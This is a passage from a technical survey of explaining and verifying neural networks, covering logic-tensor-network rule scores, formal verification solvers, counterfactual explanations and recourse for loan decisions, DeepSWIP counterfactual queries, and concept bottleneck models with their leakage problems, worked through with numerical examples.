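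An image that doesn't look like a factory to the classifier satisfies the last rule automatically, so with p = 2, the score of 0.46 is possible only if at least 29 percent of the images did look like one. Irrelevant images alone therefore don't explain the values 0.92 and 0.86. The first rule remains unclear, because its condition requires three things at once and few images may have met it. Wagner reads its score of 0.97 as showing that the model classifies a factory "whenever" it observes all three, but the average can't support that claim without knowing how many images met the condition.

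### Restricting the query

The obvious remedy is to leave the cars out. LTN has a device for this, the guarded quantifier, which applies "for all" only to cases that pass a test. Instead of asking whether the rule holds for every image, one asks whether Zebra(x) holds for every image where the condition is above, say, 0.5. In the invented example this leaves two images with the values 0.95 and 0.08, which average 0.515. (Averaging the rule's own values for those images gives the 0.53 in the table.)

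Badreddine and colleagues illustrate the difference with three cases, two of which meet the condition. The conclusion has the values 0.7 and 0.8 for those two and 0.2 for the third. An "if" rule averaged over all three cases scores (1 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3, or 0.83, because the case that fails the condition counts as fully true. The guarded version averages only the two cases that meet the condition and scores 0.75. The two versions would be equivalent in ordinary logic.

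A guard removes examples from the calculation, while an extra condition in the rule keeps them in. Wagner gives a case where the rule needs an extra condition. Suppose a network has learned to tell zebras from horses, and we ask whether everything that is not a zebra is a horse. A car is neither, so it violates the rule. If we change the condition to "a zebra or a horse, and not a zebra", the car counts in favour of the rule instead of against it.

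A guard's test must give a yes or no, so someone has to choose a threshold, and an image just below it is excluded completely. If nothing passes the test, LTN gives "for all" the value 1. A bank could ask about all late payers with a stable income and get a perfect score because its data contains no such applicants. A truth value should therefore be reported with the number of cases that met the condition.

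Even among relevant cases, an average can hide a rare exception. With 99 typical zebras and one exception, the rule scores 0.95 with p = 1 and 0.90 with p = 2. This may be acceptable for learning what the network usually does, but a user who wants to know whether it ever does otherwise should look at the individual cases. In LTN, a formula without "for all" returns a separate truth value for each case, so the user can sort the values and inspect the cases with the lowest ones.

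It also matters to anyone who wants to reason from the answers. In the set with 98 cars, the rule scores 0.97 and the exception meets the condition to a degree of 0.97. A reader would infer from these two facts that the network classifies the animal as a zebra, but Zebra(x) is only 0.08. Wagner proposes to test for such failures systematically by deriving the consequences of the formulas a network satisfies and querying the network about each one.

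Wagner concedes that the user must still specify which behaviour to check. Wagner repeated a well-known experiment in which a classifier learns to tell wolves from huskies using 80 photographs in which every wolf and no husky has snow behind it. Querying Wolf(x) → Snow(x) on 1,000 further images confirmed that the classifier had learned to use snow as a shortcut, but Wagner had put the snow in the training photographs deliberately and so knew to ask about it. Wagner suggests first using other explanation methods, such as highlighting the parts of a single image that affected its classification, to find out what is worth asking.

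### From a dataset to every possible input

A truth value describes only the images we use, however carefully we choose them. In a note to the 2024 article, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez explain that "for all x" covers the available examples in LTN, whereas in logic it can cover an infinite set. They conjecture that only symbolic reasoning can extrapolate beyond what a network can generalise to, but offer no proof.

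Badreddine and colleagues describe a search for counterexamples that tests whether a formula follows from a knowledge base, the set of rules the network is trained to satisfy. They look for network weights that satisfy the knowledge base to at least a chosen degree but violate the formula. Their test concerns all the networks that training might produce, whereas a bank that has already trained D wants to keep the weights fixed and search over applications.

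In formal verification, a solver takes a network, a region of inputs and a property, and looks for an input in the region that violates the property. It may find a counterexample, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

For example, suppose a very small network has one input, x, which is an applicant's salary relative to the average, scaled to run from −1 to 1. Two hidden units compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and the risk score is their sum. Such units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, are common in real networks. The bank wants to know whether the score can exceed 1.5.

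1. The solver reverses the property and looks for an x with a score above 1.5.
2. It calculates bounds. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the score is at most 2. This doesn't rule out a violation.
3. It splits the problem according to whether x is negative. If x is 0 or more, the second unit is zero and the score is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit is zero and the score is −x, which is again at most 1.
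4. Neither part can contain a violation, so the property holds for every x from −1 to 1.

Testing a million salaries would also have found no violation, but it would have left the values in between unchecked. If the bank had asked whether the score can exceed 0.9, the solver would have found x = 1, with a score of 1. Anyone can confirm such a counterexample by running the network on it.

The work of splitting grows very quickly with the number of units. Each unit can be on or off, so 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds let a solver discard most of them without checking them. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 such units each. The properties covered whole ranges of distances, angles and speeds, such as every situation in which the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

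Solvers have since improved greatly, and an annual competition called VNN-COMP compares them. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended sets of benchmark problems. α,β-CROWN, which combines fast bounds with splitting, won, as it had every year since 2021. The problems range from small controllers to image classifiers with millions of parameters. For the large classifiers, the question is usually narrow, such as whether a particular photograph keeps its label when each pixel changes very slightly. Such a proof covers infinitely many images, all of which look almost exactly like the original.

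### Verifying statements about concepts

*Fanoos*, an early system by Bayani and Mitsch (2020), used verification methods to answer users' questions about a network interactively. A user could ask when the network behaves in a certain way, or what it does in certain circumstances. The system divided the input space into boxes, bounded the network's output on each box, and described the relevant boxes using named predicates. If the description was too detailed or too vague, the user could ask for a more or less abstract one. Bayani and Mitsch demonstrated the system on a controller that balances a double pendulum and on a model of processor usage.

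Fanoos relied on predicates that people had defined in advance over the network's inputs and outputs. For example, "the pole is moving fast" is a range of values for one input, which a solver can use directly. "Horse-like and striped" has no such definition in terms of pixels. The only definition available is the probe, so the condition is itself the output of a large part of the network.

One could start the search at the probe's layer and treat its activations as the inputs. In the loan classifier's two-unit layer, for example, LatePayments(x) = σ(2a₁ − a₂ − 2.5), and the rest of D depends only on a₁ + 2a₂. Suppose D's output is high-risk when this sum is at least 4. We ask whether every pair of non-negative activations with LatePayments(x) of at least 0.82, which means 2a₁ − a₂ ≥ 4, leads to that output. The average late payer, at (3, 1), fits the rule. But a solver would quickly find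 the counterexample (2, 0), which meets the condition and has a sum of only 2.

This refutes the rule for the later layers of D, but perhaps no application produces the activations (2, 0). To check this, the solver must include the earlier layers and search over applications. That is feasible if D is small, because the bank can state the permitted range of each field on the form.

With photographs, even this is difficult. An input to GoogLeNet consists of about 150,000 numbers, and hardly any combination of them looks like a photograph. Nobody has an exact formula for those that do. A solver that searched all combinations for a striped horse that is not a zebra could return static that activates both probes. This would be a counterexample to the formula, but it would contain neither a horse nor stripes. A proof that no counterexample exists would cover only what the probes classify as striped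 and horse-like, so it would miss any real striped horse that they don't detect.

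## Asking what would have changed a decision

An applicant refused by the bank cares less about whether a rule holds for every possible application than about what would have changed one decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed answering with the nearest counterfactual, the accepted application that differs least from the refused one. In the paper's example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. A lender can give this answer without disclosing how its model works, and the applicant can use it to understand the refusal, contest it, or do better next time.

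### Finding the nearest accepted application

Training holds the applications fixed and adjusts the weights. The search for a counterfactual holds the weights fixed and adjusts the application. Wachter and colleagues look for the altered application x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is the model's output, y′ is the output the applicant wants, and d measures how far x′ is from the original application x. The number λ determines how much it costs to miss the target. The search starts with a small λ and raises it until the output is close enough to y′.

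The simple lender from earlier lends when salary + 5 × balance reaches $225,000, so the applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. Wachter and colleagues measure distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical applicant is from the median, and adding the results. If this deviation is $20,000 for salaries and $5,000 for balances, closing the gap by raising only the salary means a distance of 25,000/20,000 = 1.25. Raising only the balance means a distance of 5,000/5,000 = 1, because the balance counts five times and needs to rise by only $5,000, so the search raises the balance. With the score in thousands of dollars, the search stops $20,000 short of the threshold when λ = 0.001, $2,000 short when λ = 0.01 and $200 short when λ = 0.1, so the recommended balance approaches $30,000 as λ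 grows.

The answer depends on the distance measure as well as the lender. If balances typically varied by only $2,500, the second route would have a distance of 2, and the search would return a salary of $100,000 instead. If we kept $5,000 but squared the scaled changes before adding them, the nearest accepted application would have $9,756 more salary and $3,049 more savings. Wachter and colleagues prefer the unsquared sum because the search then tends to change only a few features, which makes the answer easier to understand.

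A neural network's output can rise and fall irregularly, so the search may settle on an application that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. They suggest offering the other results as alternatives, since an applicant may find one easier to achieve even if it differs slightly more from the original application.

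They tried this on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and the score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They asked what would have given each of five students an average prediction. The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but with a crude distance measure the search proposed values such as 0.9 and −1.0. When they allowed only 0 or 1, it proposed a grade-point average of −1.6 for one student. The scaled distance removed the impossible grades. One answer was then that a black student with an LSAT score of 28 would have had an average prediction if the student had been white and had scored 33.5. This shows that the network's prediction depends on a protected attribute, although it is useless as advice to the student.

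### Ruling out answers nobody can use

Restricting race to two values takes one line of code. Other conditions relate the altered case to the original one. For example, an applicant cannot become younger or earn a degree by next month.

State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, let users write such conditions as linear constraints. Their tool uses constraint logic programming, in which a program lists conditions and a solver works out which values meet all of them. If F is the actual case and CE the contrasting one, a user can write

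CE.age ≥ F.age

CE.birthplace = F.birthplace

Constraints can also link several features. If "degree" is 1 for graduates and 0 for everyone else, the following constraint means that a degree takes at least three years:

CE.age − F.age ≥ 3 × (CE.degree − F.degree)

The solver may then compare a 30-year-old without a degree to a graduate of 33, but not to a graduate of 31.

REASONX works on decision trees, because each path through a tree amounts to a list of inequalities. In the simplest example State and colleagues give, a tree assigns a case to class 0 if x₁ + x₂ < 5 and to class 1 otherwise. The case (2, 2) is in class 0, so a contrasting case must satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≥ 5. If the user adds that x₁ cannot change, the answer is x₂ ≥ 3, and the nearest such case is (2, 3). The user gets the whole range before asking for the nearest case, and can use the answer as a constraint in the next question.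 The user can also leave the original case incomplete by specifying only x₁ = 2, and the same range then applies to every case with that value. If no case satisfies the constraints, REASONX returns no answer.

To question a neural network this way, one must first train a tree to imitate it, so the answers are only as reliable as the imitation. REASONX can test an answer by drawing 10,000 points from the range the answer describes and running the original network on each.

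State and colleagues compared REASONX with DiCE, a library that searches for several different counterfactuals at once. They used Adult Income, a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model was a large ensemble of trees, which a single tree three levels deep imitated with 92.1 percent fidelity. DiCE found counterfactuals for all 100 test cases and REASONX for 96. The nearest counterfactuals from REASONX had an average distance of 0.065, compared with 0.82 or more for DiCE. However, REASONX measures the distance to the point where the small tree changes its prediction, and State and colleagues acknowledge that the original model may change its prediction somewhere else. They do not report how many of the nearest points changed the original model's prediction.

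### Answers that work and answers that obey the rules

Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, avoid the imitation tree by using logic only to propose changes and running the network itself on each proposal. They write the rules in answer set programming, where a solver lists every combination of facts that the rules permit. Their network predicts the same income threshold from five features and is 82 percent accurate. The rules are:

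- Age and sex cannot change.
- Weekly hours can change by 5 or 10 in either direction.
- Education can move one level up or down.
- Occupation can change only along a list of permitted moves, such as from clerical work to management.

Consider a clerk who finished high school and works 40 hours a week. The rules permit four other values for hours, two for education and two for occupation, so there are eight ways to change one feature. PACE runs the network on these first. If none changes the prediction, it tries changing two features at once, and then all three.

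Iakovets and colleagues compared PACE with five other methods on 1,000 people. Validity is the share of people for whom a method found a change that alters the prediction. Plausibility is the share of its answers that obey the rules. They used the official version of DiCE, but wrote simplified versions of the three methods marked "style", so those results may not represent the originals. VCNet and C-CHVAE are generative networks that learn what typical cases look like and are meant to propose similar ones.

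| Method | Validity | Plausibility | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 0.240 | 1.000 | 1.24 |
| Wachter-style | 0.131 | 0.008 | 1.02 |
| VCNet-style | 0.325 | 0.452 | 1.37 |
| C-CHVAE-style | 0.531 | 0.171 | 1.53 |
| DiCE | 0.742 | 0.042 | 1.95 |
| Random search | 0.778 | 0.027 | 1.67 |

DiCE found an answer for three times as many people as PACE did, but only 4 percent of its answers obeyed the rules. Multiplying the two columns suggests that roughly 31 in 1,000 people got an answer that met both requirements with DiCE, compared with 147 with the VCNet-style method and 240 with PACE.

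PACE scores perfectly on plausibility because it proposes only plausible changes. Iakovets and colleagues ran a fairer test on 200 people, in which random search was also limited to permitted changes. Both methods then had a validity of 0.295 and changed the same number of features on average. The gain came from writing the rules down, and the logic solver added nothing in a search this small. The solver did help when they loosened the rules to allow moves of up to five steps, which gave each person about 700 options. It checked all of them and succeeded for 77 percent of people, while random search tried 80 and succeeded for 67 percent.

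PACE checks the permitted changes systematically, so its low validity means that the rules allowed no change that would alter the prediction for about three-quarters of people. These people would not learn this from a method that always returns an answer.

These rules still permit some unrealistic changes. They allow someone with a master's degree to go back to a bachelor's. They also hold age fixed while education advances, so a graduate can gain a master's degree without getting older. A clerk can become a manager in one move, but a machine operator can move only into craft and repair work. Whoever wrote the list of moves has in effect decided which workers can receive career advice. As a check that did not rely on the rules, Iakovets and colleagues measured how far the proposed cases were from the five most similar real people in the training data. The average distance was 0.354 for PACE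 and 0.944 for unrestricted search.

### Changing a field and changing a life

Even a permitted edit changes only what is recorded on a form. Wachter and colleagues deliberately used no causal model, and they were right for one purpose, finding errors in an applicant's record. If the bank has recorded an applicant's salary incorrectly, correcting it changes only that field, so the applicant can use the nearest counterfactual to see which errors would affect the decision. Wachter and colleagues also argue that accurate causal models are difficult to build and to explain to the public.

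An applicant who wants to qualify next year has a different problem, known as recourse, which is to find actions that would reverse the decision. In the savings example, the applicant saved 30 percent of any raise, so a salary of $85,000 was enough. Karimi and colleagues search over possible actions, predict how all the other features would respond to each one, and choose the action that takes the least effort among those after which the model would approve the applicant. By their measure of effort, the raise to $85,000 takes about half as much as the nearest counterfactual, which is to save another $5,000 on the same salary.

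The result also depends on whether an action adds to a variable or sets it to a fixed value. Suppose the applicant gets a raise to $80,000 and borrows $2,500 from family. If we add the loan to the usual savings, the balance is 25,000 + 1,500 + 2,500 = $29,000. The score is 80,000 + 145,000 = 225,000, and the bank lends. If we instead treat the loan as setting the balance to $27,500, we cut the balance's link to the salary and lose the extra $1,500 of savings. The score is then 217,500, and the bank refuses. Karimi and colleagues note that the causal model does not determine which treatment is right, so one has to know what the action involves.

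A causal model also separates features people can change directly from those they can change only indirectly, a distinction missing from a list of editable fields. Nobody can directly set their credit score, for example, but it may rise when their savings do. If the score is marked editable, the search may produce advice to raise it without saying how. If it is marked fixed, the search leaves out the improvement that would follow from saving more. Karimi and colleagues therefore sort features into those that cannot change, such as race, those that change only through their causes, and those a person can act on.

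Karimi and colleagues tested the approach on German credit data. One refused applicant was a 32-year-old man who wanted $1,938 over 24 months. The nearest counterfactual in which he got the loan was the same man at 38. Advice based on a causal model was to apply the following year for $800 less, which the model predicted would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42 percent less effort. Across 50 refused applicants, advice based on the nearest counterfactual took an average of 39 percent more effort than the causal advice when the lender used logistic regression, and 65 percent more when it used a decision tree. These comparisons assume that the causal model's equations are true, but the researchers drew its diagram themselves and estimated the equations by linear regression.

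Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, proved that the advice cannot be guaranteed without this assumption. Unless the features a person changes affect no others, one must in general know the true equations, and no amount of data can establish them. The paper suggests two weaker kinds of advice that still need a causal diagram.

The first kind of advice uses many equations that fit the data to predict a range of outcomes for the applicant. It recommends an action only if the average predicted chance of approval exceeds 0.5 by some multiple of its standard deviation. With an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, an action passes if the required margin is zero but fails if the margin is one standard deviation, because the average would have to be 0.7. A larger margin makes the recommendation safer but requires the applicant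 to do more. The second kind of advice uses the average effect of an action on similar people instead of predicting the individual's outcome. This requires fewer assumptions, but it answers a question about intervention instead of a counterfactual one. In experiments on loan data, both were more reliable than advice from a single set of fitted equations.

The lender may also change its model. State and colleagues trained one decision tree on each half of the Adult Income data, to imitate a model that is retrained as new data arrive. For one 61-year-old, the first tree changed its prediction when capital gains exceeded $5,095.50, and the second when they exceeded $5,119. Someone who had followed the first tree's nearest counterfactual would not have changed the second tree's prediction. Nearest counterfactuals are especially vulnerable to retraining because they lie just past the decision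 boundary.

### Counterfactuals in a program that contains a network

The causal models so far have been equations between recorded features. A causal model can also consist of logical rules about concepts, where a neural network estimates from an image or a form how likely each concept is. DeepProbLog is a language for writing programs that combine such rules with neural networks. Its ordinary queries are about association, and *DeepSWIP* (Habib, Belle and He, June 2026) adds counterfactual queries.

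Their example is a traffic monitor. A network looks at a picture of the road and gives "free" a probability of 0.30 and "queued" 0.70. The program contains two other chance facts, rain with probability 0.20 and roadworks with probability 0.10, and five rules:

- There is an incident if there are both rain and roadworks.
- The road is congested if traffic is queued.
- The road is congested if there is an incident.
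- Drivers are delayed if the road is congested.
- Drivers reroute if there is an incident.

Suppose it rained and the road was congested. What would have happened if someone had prevented the congestion? DeepSWIP answers in four steps:

1. Run the network once and freeze its output, so that "queued" becomes an ordinary chance fact with probability 0.70. The method changes symbols in the program and leaves the network's internal activations alone.
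2. Cut the changed variable off from its causes. The rule about delays now refers to a new fact, "congestion as set", which is false.
3. Keep the original rules for congestion under another name, "congestion as observed", and record as evidence that this was true and that it rained.
4. Add up the probabilities of all the situations that fit the evidence. Then add up those in which the queried outcome also occurs, and divide the second total by the first.

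Each of these totals is a weighted model count. The third step is easy to miss because Habib and colleagues' general algorithm discards the rules for the changed variable, although their worked example keeps them under the new name. Without those rules, we could learn nothing about the causes of the congestion from observing it.

With rain in the evidence, there are four situations to consider:

| Traffic | Roadworks | Probability, including rain | Congestion observed | Drivers reroute |
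|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queued | Yes | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.014 | Yes | Yes |
| Queued | No | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.126 | Yes | No |
| Free | Yes | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.006 | Yes | Yes |
| Free | No | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054 | No | No |

The first three fit the evidence, and their probabilities add up to 0.146. Drivers are delayed in none of them once congestion is set to false, so the probability of delay is 0. They reroute in the first and third, whose probabilities add up to 0.020, so the probability of rerouting is 0.020/0.146, or 0.137. The probability of rain cancels out, which leaves 0.10/0.73.

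If we knew only that it was raining, the probability of rerouting after the same intervention would be 0.10, which is the probability of roadworks. The observed congestion raises that probability to 0.137 because an incident is one possible explanation for the congestion. This is the abduction step from the salary example, applied to probabilities.

### Calibration and rare evidence

The network's output affects the second answer even though the intervention overrides congestion. If the network had given "queued" a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.70, the probability of the evidence given rain would have been 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the answer would have been 0.10/0.37, or 0.27. With a queue less likely, roadworks become a more likely explanation for the congestion.

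Accuracy alone doesn't prevent such errors. Networks that give "queued" a probability of 0.51, 0.70 and 0.99 all classify the picture the same way, but the probability of rerouting is 0.18, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively. The network needs to be calibrated, so that traffic is queued in 70 percent of the pictures to which it gives 0.70.

An error in the network's output changes the answer more when the evidence is unlikely. Suppose the true probabilities of queued traffic and of roadworks are both 0.01. On a rainy day, congestion has a probability of 0.0199, and the answer is 0.01/0.0199, or 0.50. If the network outputs 0.02 instead of 0.01 for queued traffic, the answer falls to 0.34. In the original program, an error of the same size, from 0.70 to 0.71, changes the answer only from 0.137 to 0.135.

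Habib and colleagues prove a general worst-case limit on this sensitivity, proportional to 1/P(evidence). In this example, rain could be very rare without affecting the answer, because it appears in both counts and cancels out. Better training can make the network's probabilities more accurate, but the calculation still divides by P(evidence). This is a problem for explaining unusual cases, which people often ask about.

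A network's errors don't affect the answer if its output affects only the variable that the intervention sets and the evidence doesn't include that variable. In the traffic program, this happens when we know about the rain but not the congestion.

### How well it works

The established method for such programs builds a twin network, which contains one copy of the rules for what happened and another for what would have happened, and feeds the same chance facts to both. DeepSWIP avoids most of this duplication. Habib and colleagues compared the two methods on images of simple objects, using networks that recognise shape, size and colour, and rules about whether an object can roll, can be stacked, is stable or is risky on a shelf. For each of 500 images, they asked all four questions as if the object had had each of six shapes, which makes 12,000 queries. The methods agreed on every query, and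 DeepSWIP took an average of 3.57 milliseconds per query, compared with 7.65 for the twin network.

Theory already implies that the two methods give the same answers, so their agreement shows that the code works. The comparison with the objects' true properties is more informative. The error was zero for rolling and stability, which in these rules depend only on shape. The intervention sets the shape, so mistakes by the shape network, the least accurate at 88.9 percent, could not affect these answers. Stacking and shelf risk also depend on size, which the network recognised with 98.7 percent accuracy. Their typical (root-mean-square) errors were 0.058 and 0.082, on a scale where the true answer is 0 or 1.

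In a second experiment, Habib and colleagues deliberately worsened calibration by adding increasing noise to the sensors. They simulated 5,000 traffic episodes, each with a restricted lane and again with the lane open to everyone. The true average throughput with the lane open was 248.2. Estimates that relied directly on the network's probabilities were 4.75 too low without added noise and 9.55 too low with the most noise.

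A standard statistical correction, which uses observed outcomes to adjust the model's predictions, then removed nearly all of this bias. Suppose the lane is open in a random half of the episodes, and the model predicts a throughput of 240 with the lane open when the truth is 250. Each open-lane episode counts as 240 plus twice the error of 10, or 260, and each restricted one counts as 240, so the average is 250. This works for averages over many episodes when the policy was assigned at random. A simple comparison of the two groups' averages did about as well. The correction can't fix the model's answer about one particular traffic jam or applicant.

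Habib and colleagues call DeepSWIP exact, meaning that its answers are exact for the program and probabilities it is given. They point out that if a network is badly calibrated, the answer can be "exactly wrong" about the world. The answer can also be wrong if the rules, which a person wrote, are wrong. The traffic program assumes that rain and queues are independent once the network has processed the picture, and that incidents cause drivers to reroute. If its author had made congestion the cause instead, DeepSWIP would have computed the probability of rerouting as 0 instead of 0.137, and the calculation would have been just as exact.

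## Changing a concept inside the network

DeepSWIP's counterfactuals begin after the network has finished, with its output frozen. To find out what a network would have decided had it judged a concept differently, we have to change the concept partway through the network's own computation. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design that makes this easy. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, predicts a list of named concepts from the input. The second, f, predicts the answer from those concepts and nothing else:

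input x → concepts g(x) → answer f(g(x))

Suppose the bank rebuilds D in this way with two concepts, "late payments" and "stable income", and f is

log-odds of default = 2 × late − 3 × stable + 0.5

The function σ converts log-odds to a probability. For one applicant, g gives late payments a score of 0.8 and stable income a score of 0.3. The log-odds are 1.6 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.2, so the probability of default is σ(1.2) = 0.77 and the bank refuses the loan. The loan officer notices that the applicant is a teacher whose school pays salaries over ten months of the year. The income is stable, but g scored it low because of the gaps in July and August. The officer sets the stable income score to 1. The log-odds become 1.6 − 3 + 0.5 = −0.9, the probability of default falls to 0.29, and the bank lends.

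Changing a concept's score inside the network shows how its prediction would change, and can also correct an error. It doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the thing itself in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it. Correcting the model's score for swelling can improve its prediction, but making a patient's knee swell would not give them arthritis. The correction also applies to only one case. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the model will give the same wrong score next time.

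### How much accuracy corrections recover

Koh and colleagues trained bottleneck models in three ways. For the independent model, they trained f on the true concepts. For the sequential model, they trained g first and then trained f on g's predictions. For the joint model, they trained both at once, using a loss equal to the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

They used two tasks. In the first, the model grades arthritis from 0 to 3 on knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrow joint space. In the second, it identifies 200 species of birds from 112 attributes such as wing colour. Before any corrections, the errors were:

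| Model | Arthritis grade, typical (root-mean-square) error | Birds, share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |

The bottleneck made the bird models worse but not the X-ray models. The researchers then replaced predicted concepts with the true values from the dataset, as an expert might. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from just over 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped substantially with the birds, but only after the researchers had corrected several groups of attributes, partly because they chose the groups at random and many were irrelevant to the bird.

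These gains are probably near the upper end of what to expect. Radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the arthritis grade, so the true values provide much of the information needed to predict it. A bank has no comparable official definition of a bad borrower. In the bird experiment, the simulated expert never made a mistake, and every bird of a species had the same attributes.

How a model was trained affected how much corrections helped it. The independent model did best when all ten X-ray concepts were corrected, because its f was trained on true values, but slightly worse than the others when none were. Corrections helped less when f was a simple weighted sum, as in the loan example, than when it was a small neural network. Koh and colleagues could not explain this difference.

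### Choosing what to correct

An officer with time to check only one concept has to choose which one. For the X-rays, Koh and colleagues corrected concepts in the same order for every patient. In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) instead chose concepts separately for each case, using photographs of animals with 85 attributes. Accuracy rose faster when they corrected the most uncertain concept predictions first than when they chose at random.

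In the loan example, if g is well calibrated, a score of 0.3 means that a check has a 30 percent chance of finding a stable income. Finding one would lower the probability of default to 0.29 and reverse the refusal. Otherwise the score drops to 0, the probability rises to 0.89, and the refusal stands. Checking for late payments has a 20 percent chance of finding none, which would lower the probability to 0.40 and also reverse the refusal. The officer should therefore check the income first. Choosing the most uncertain concept would also put income first, since 0.3 is closer to 0.5 than 0.8 is, but that rule doesn't account for each concept's weight. A concept with a score of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1 would be the most uncertain, yet correcting it could move the log-odds by at most 0.05.

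Training can also prepare a model for corrections. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods from earlier work. One randomly replaces some predicted concepts with their true values during training, so that the later layers learn to respond to them. The other adds a loss term that rewards good performance after corrections.

### Correcting an ordinary network

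A concept bottleneck needs concept labels during training, and many networks already exist without one. Laguna and colleagues correct such a network in three steps. They train a probe q to read the concepts from the activations z at one layer. They then search for new activations z′ that minimise

λ × (error of q(z′) against the corrected concepts) + distance from z to z′

Finally, they run the remaining layers on z′. The search has the same structure as Wachter's search for the nearest accepted application, but it changes activations instead of the application's fields.

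The two-unit layer of D from earlier shows how this can fail. The probe depends on 2a₁ − a₂, and the rest of D depends only on a₁ + 2a₂. The average late payer has the activations (3, 1), so the probe's sum is 5. If the officer corrects "late payments" to the value typical of a clean record, which has a sum of 0, the nearest activations with that sum are (1, 2). The probe's output then matches a clean record, but a₁ + 2a₂ is 5 both before and after the edit, so D's output doesn't change.

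Laguna and colleagues define a model's intervenability as the average amount by which corrections reduce its loss. If the teacher in the loan example repays, the loss is −ln(1 − 0.77), or about 1.46, before the correction and 0.34 after it, so the correction reduces the loss by 1.12. To increase intervenability in an ordinary network, they retrain the layers that follow the edited activations to give better answers when those activations are corrected. In D, retraining might make the later layers depend on 3a₁ + a₂ instead. The same edit would then lower that sum from 10 to 5.

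They tested this on chest X-rays, where the network had to detect any abnormality and the concepts were 13 other labels from radiologists' reports. Corrections did not help the original network. After retraining, they helped more than they did in a concept bottleneck model. The retrained network was also slightly better without corrections, scoring 0.808 against 0.789 for the original and 0.765 for the bottleneck model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On simulated data, retraining still worked with as little as 0.5 percent of the labelled examples.

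A doctor who wants better predictions has good reason to retrain. But the successful corrections apply to the retrained network, so someone who wants to know how the original network reached its decisions learns more from the failed ones, which suggest that the original relied little on what the probe had found.

### Leakage

A concept score can carry information unrelated to the concept. Suppose two applicants both have a stable income and a late-payments score of 0.8. The second also has large debts, which often lead to default, but the model has no concept for debt. Joint training can encode the debt in the stable-income score by giving the first applicant 0.9 and the second 0.6. Both scores are above 0.5, so the concept looks accurate. The model's predicted probability of default is 0.35 for the first applicant and 0.57 for the second, and the bank refuses only the second.

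Now the officer correctly sets the second applicant's score to 1. The probability falls to 0.29, and the bank lends to someone who is likely to default. The correction erased the only trace of the debts, which the old score had carried through leakage. Leakage differs from a reasoning shortcut, in which the model satisfies every rule but a concept has the wrong meaning altogether.

Koh and colleagues saw a similar effect in a joint X-ray model with a λ of only 0.01, so training put little weight on accurate concepts. Replacing the model's predicted concepts with the true values slightly increased its error. Laguna and colleagues added a bottleneck to a trained network and found that corrections could also reduce accuracy when the concepts did not cover everything relevant. Independent training avoids the problem in the loan example because f is trained only on true concepts, but the bank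 would then lose all the information about debts.

This loss can be large. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept only a quarter of the bird attributes, a standard bottleneck model identified 56 percent of the birds, compared with 71 percent for an ordinary network. Many newer designs therefore deliberately let extra information through. A concept embedding model (CEM) uses the input to compute two lists of numbers for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept's score. The CEM identified 74 percent of the birds. A correction chooses one of the two lists, but that list still depends on the photograph, so it still carries the extra information.

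That is useful until the photographs change. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added random black and white specks to the test images. When they corrected every concept, a standard bottleneck model was as accurate on the speckled photographs as on the clean ones, because f received exactly the same values. The CEM was still much less accurate on the speckled ones, because the noise reached its answer through the extra information. They call this leakage poisoning.

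Their own design, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed list of numbers and adds a part that depends on the input:

list used = fixed list + (1 − H) × input-dependent part

H measures the uncertainty of the concept's score p. When p = 0.5, H is 1, which removes the input-dependent part. At p = 0.9, H is 0.47, so about half of that part remains, and at p = 0.99 about 92 percent remains. Speckled images tend to produce uncertain scores, so the model relies more on the fixed lists for them. Training also drops the input-dependent part at random so that f learns to work without it.

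After corrections on speckled images, MixCEM was up to about 48 percent more accurate than the CEM. Before any corrections, noise still greatly reduced its accuracy. With specks on 5 percent of the pixels and using a quarter of the bird attributes, MixCEM identified 30 percent of the birds and the CEM 24 percent, whereas both identified about 74 percent on clean photographs. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for corrections: a corrected model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that sees only the corrected concepts. MixCEM usually met this standard, and the exceptions were on two datasets with unreliable concept labels. No such design helps if the image is too poor for even the expert to recognise the concept.

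### Concept bottlenecks in language models

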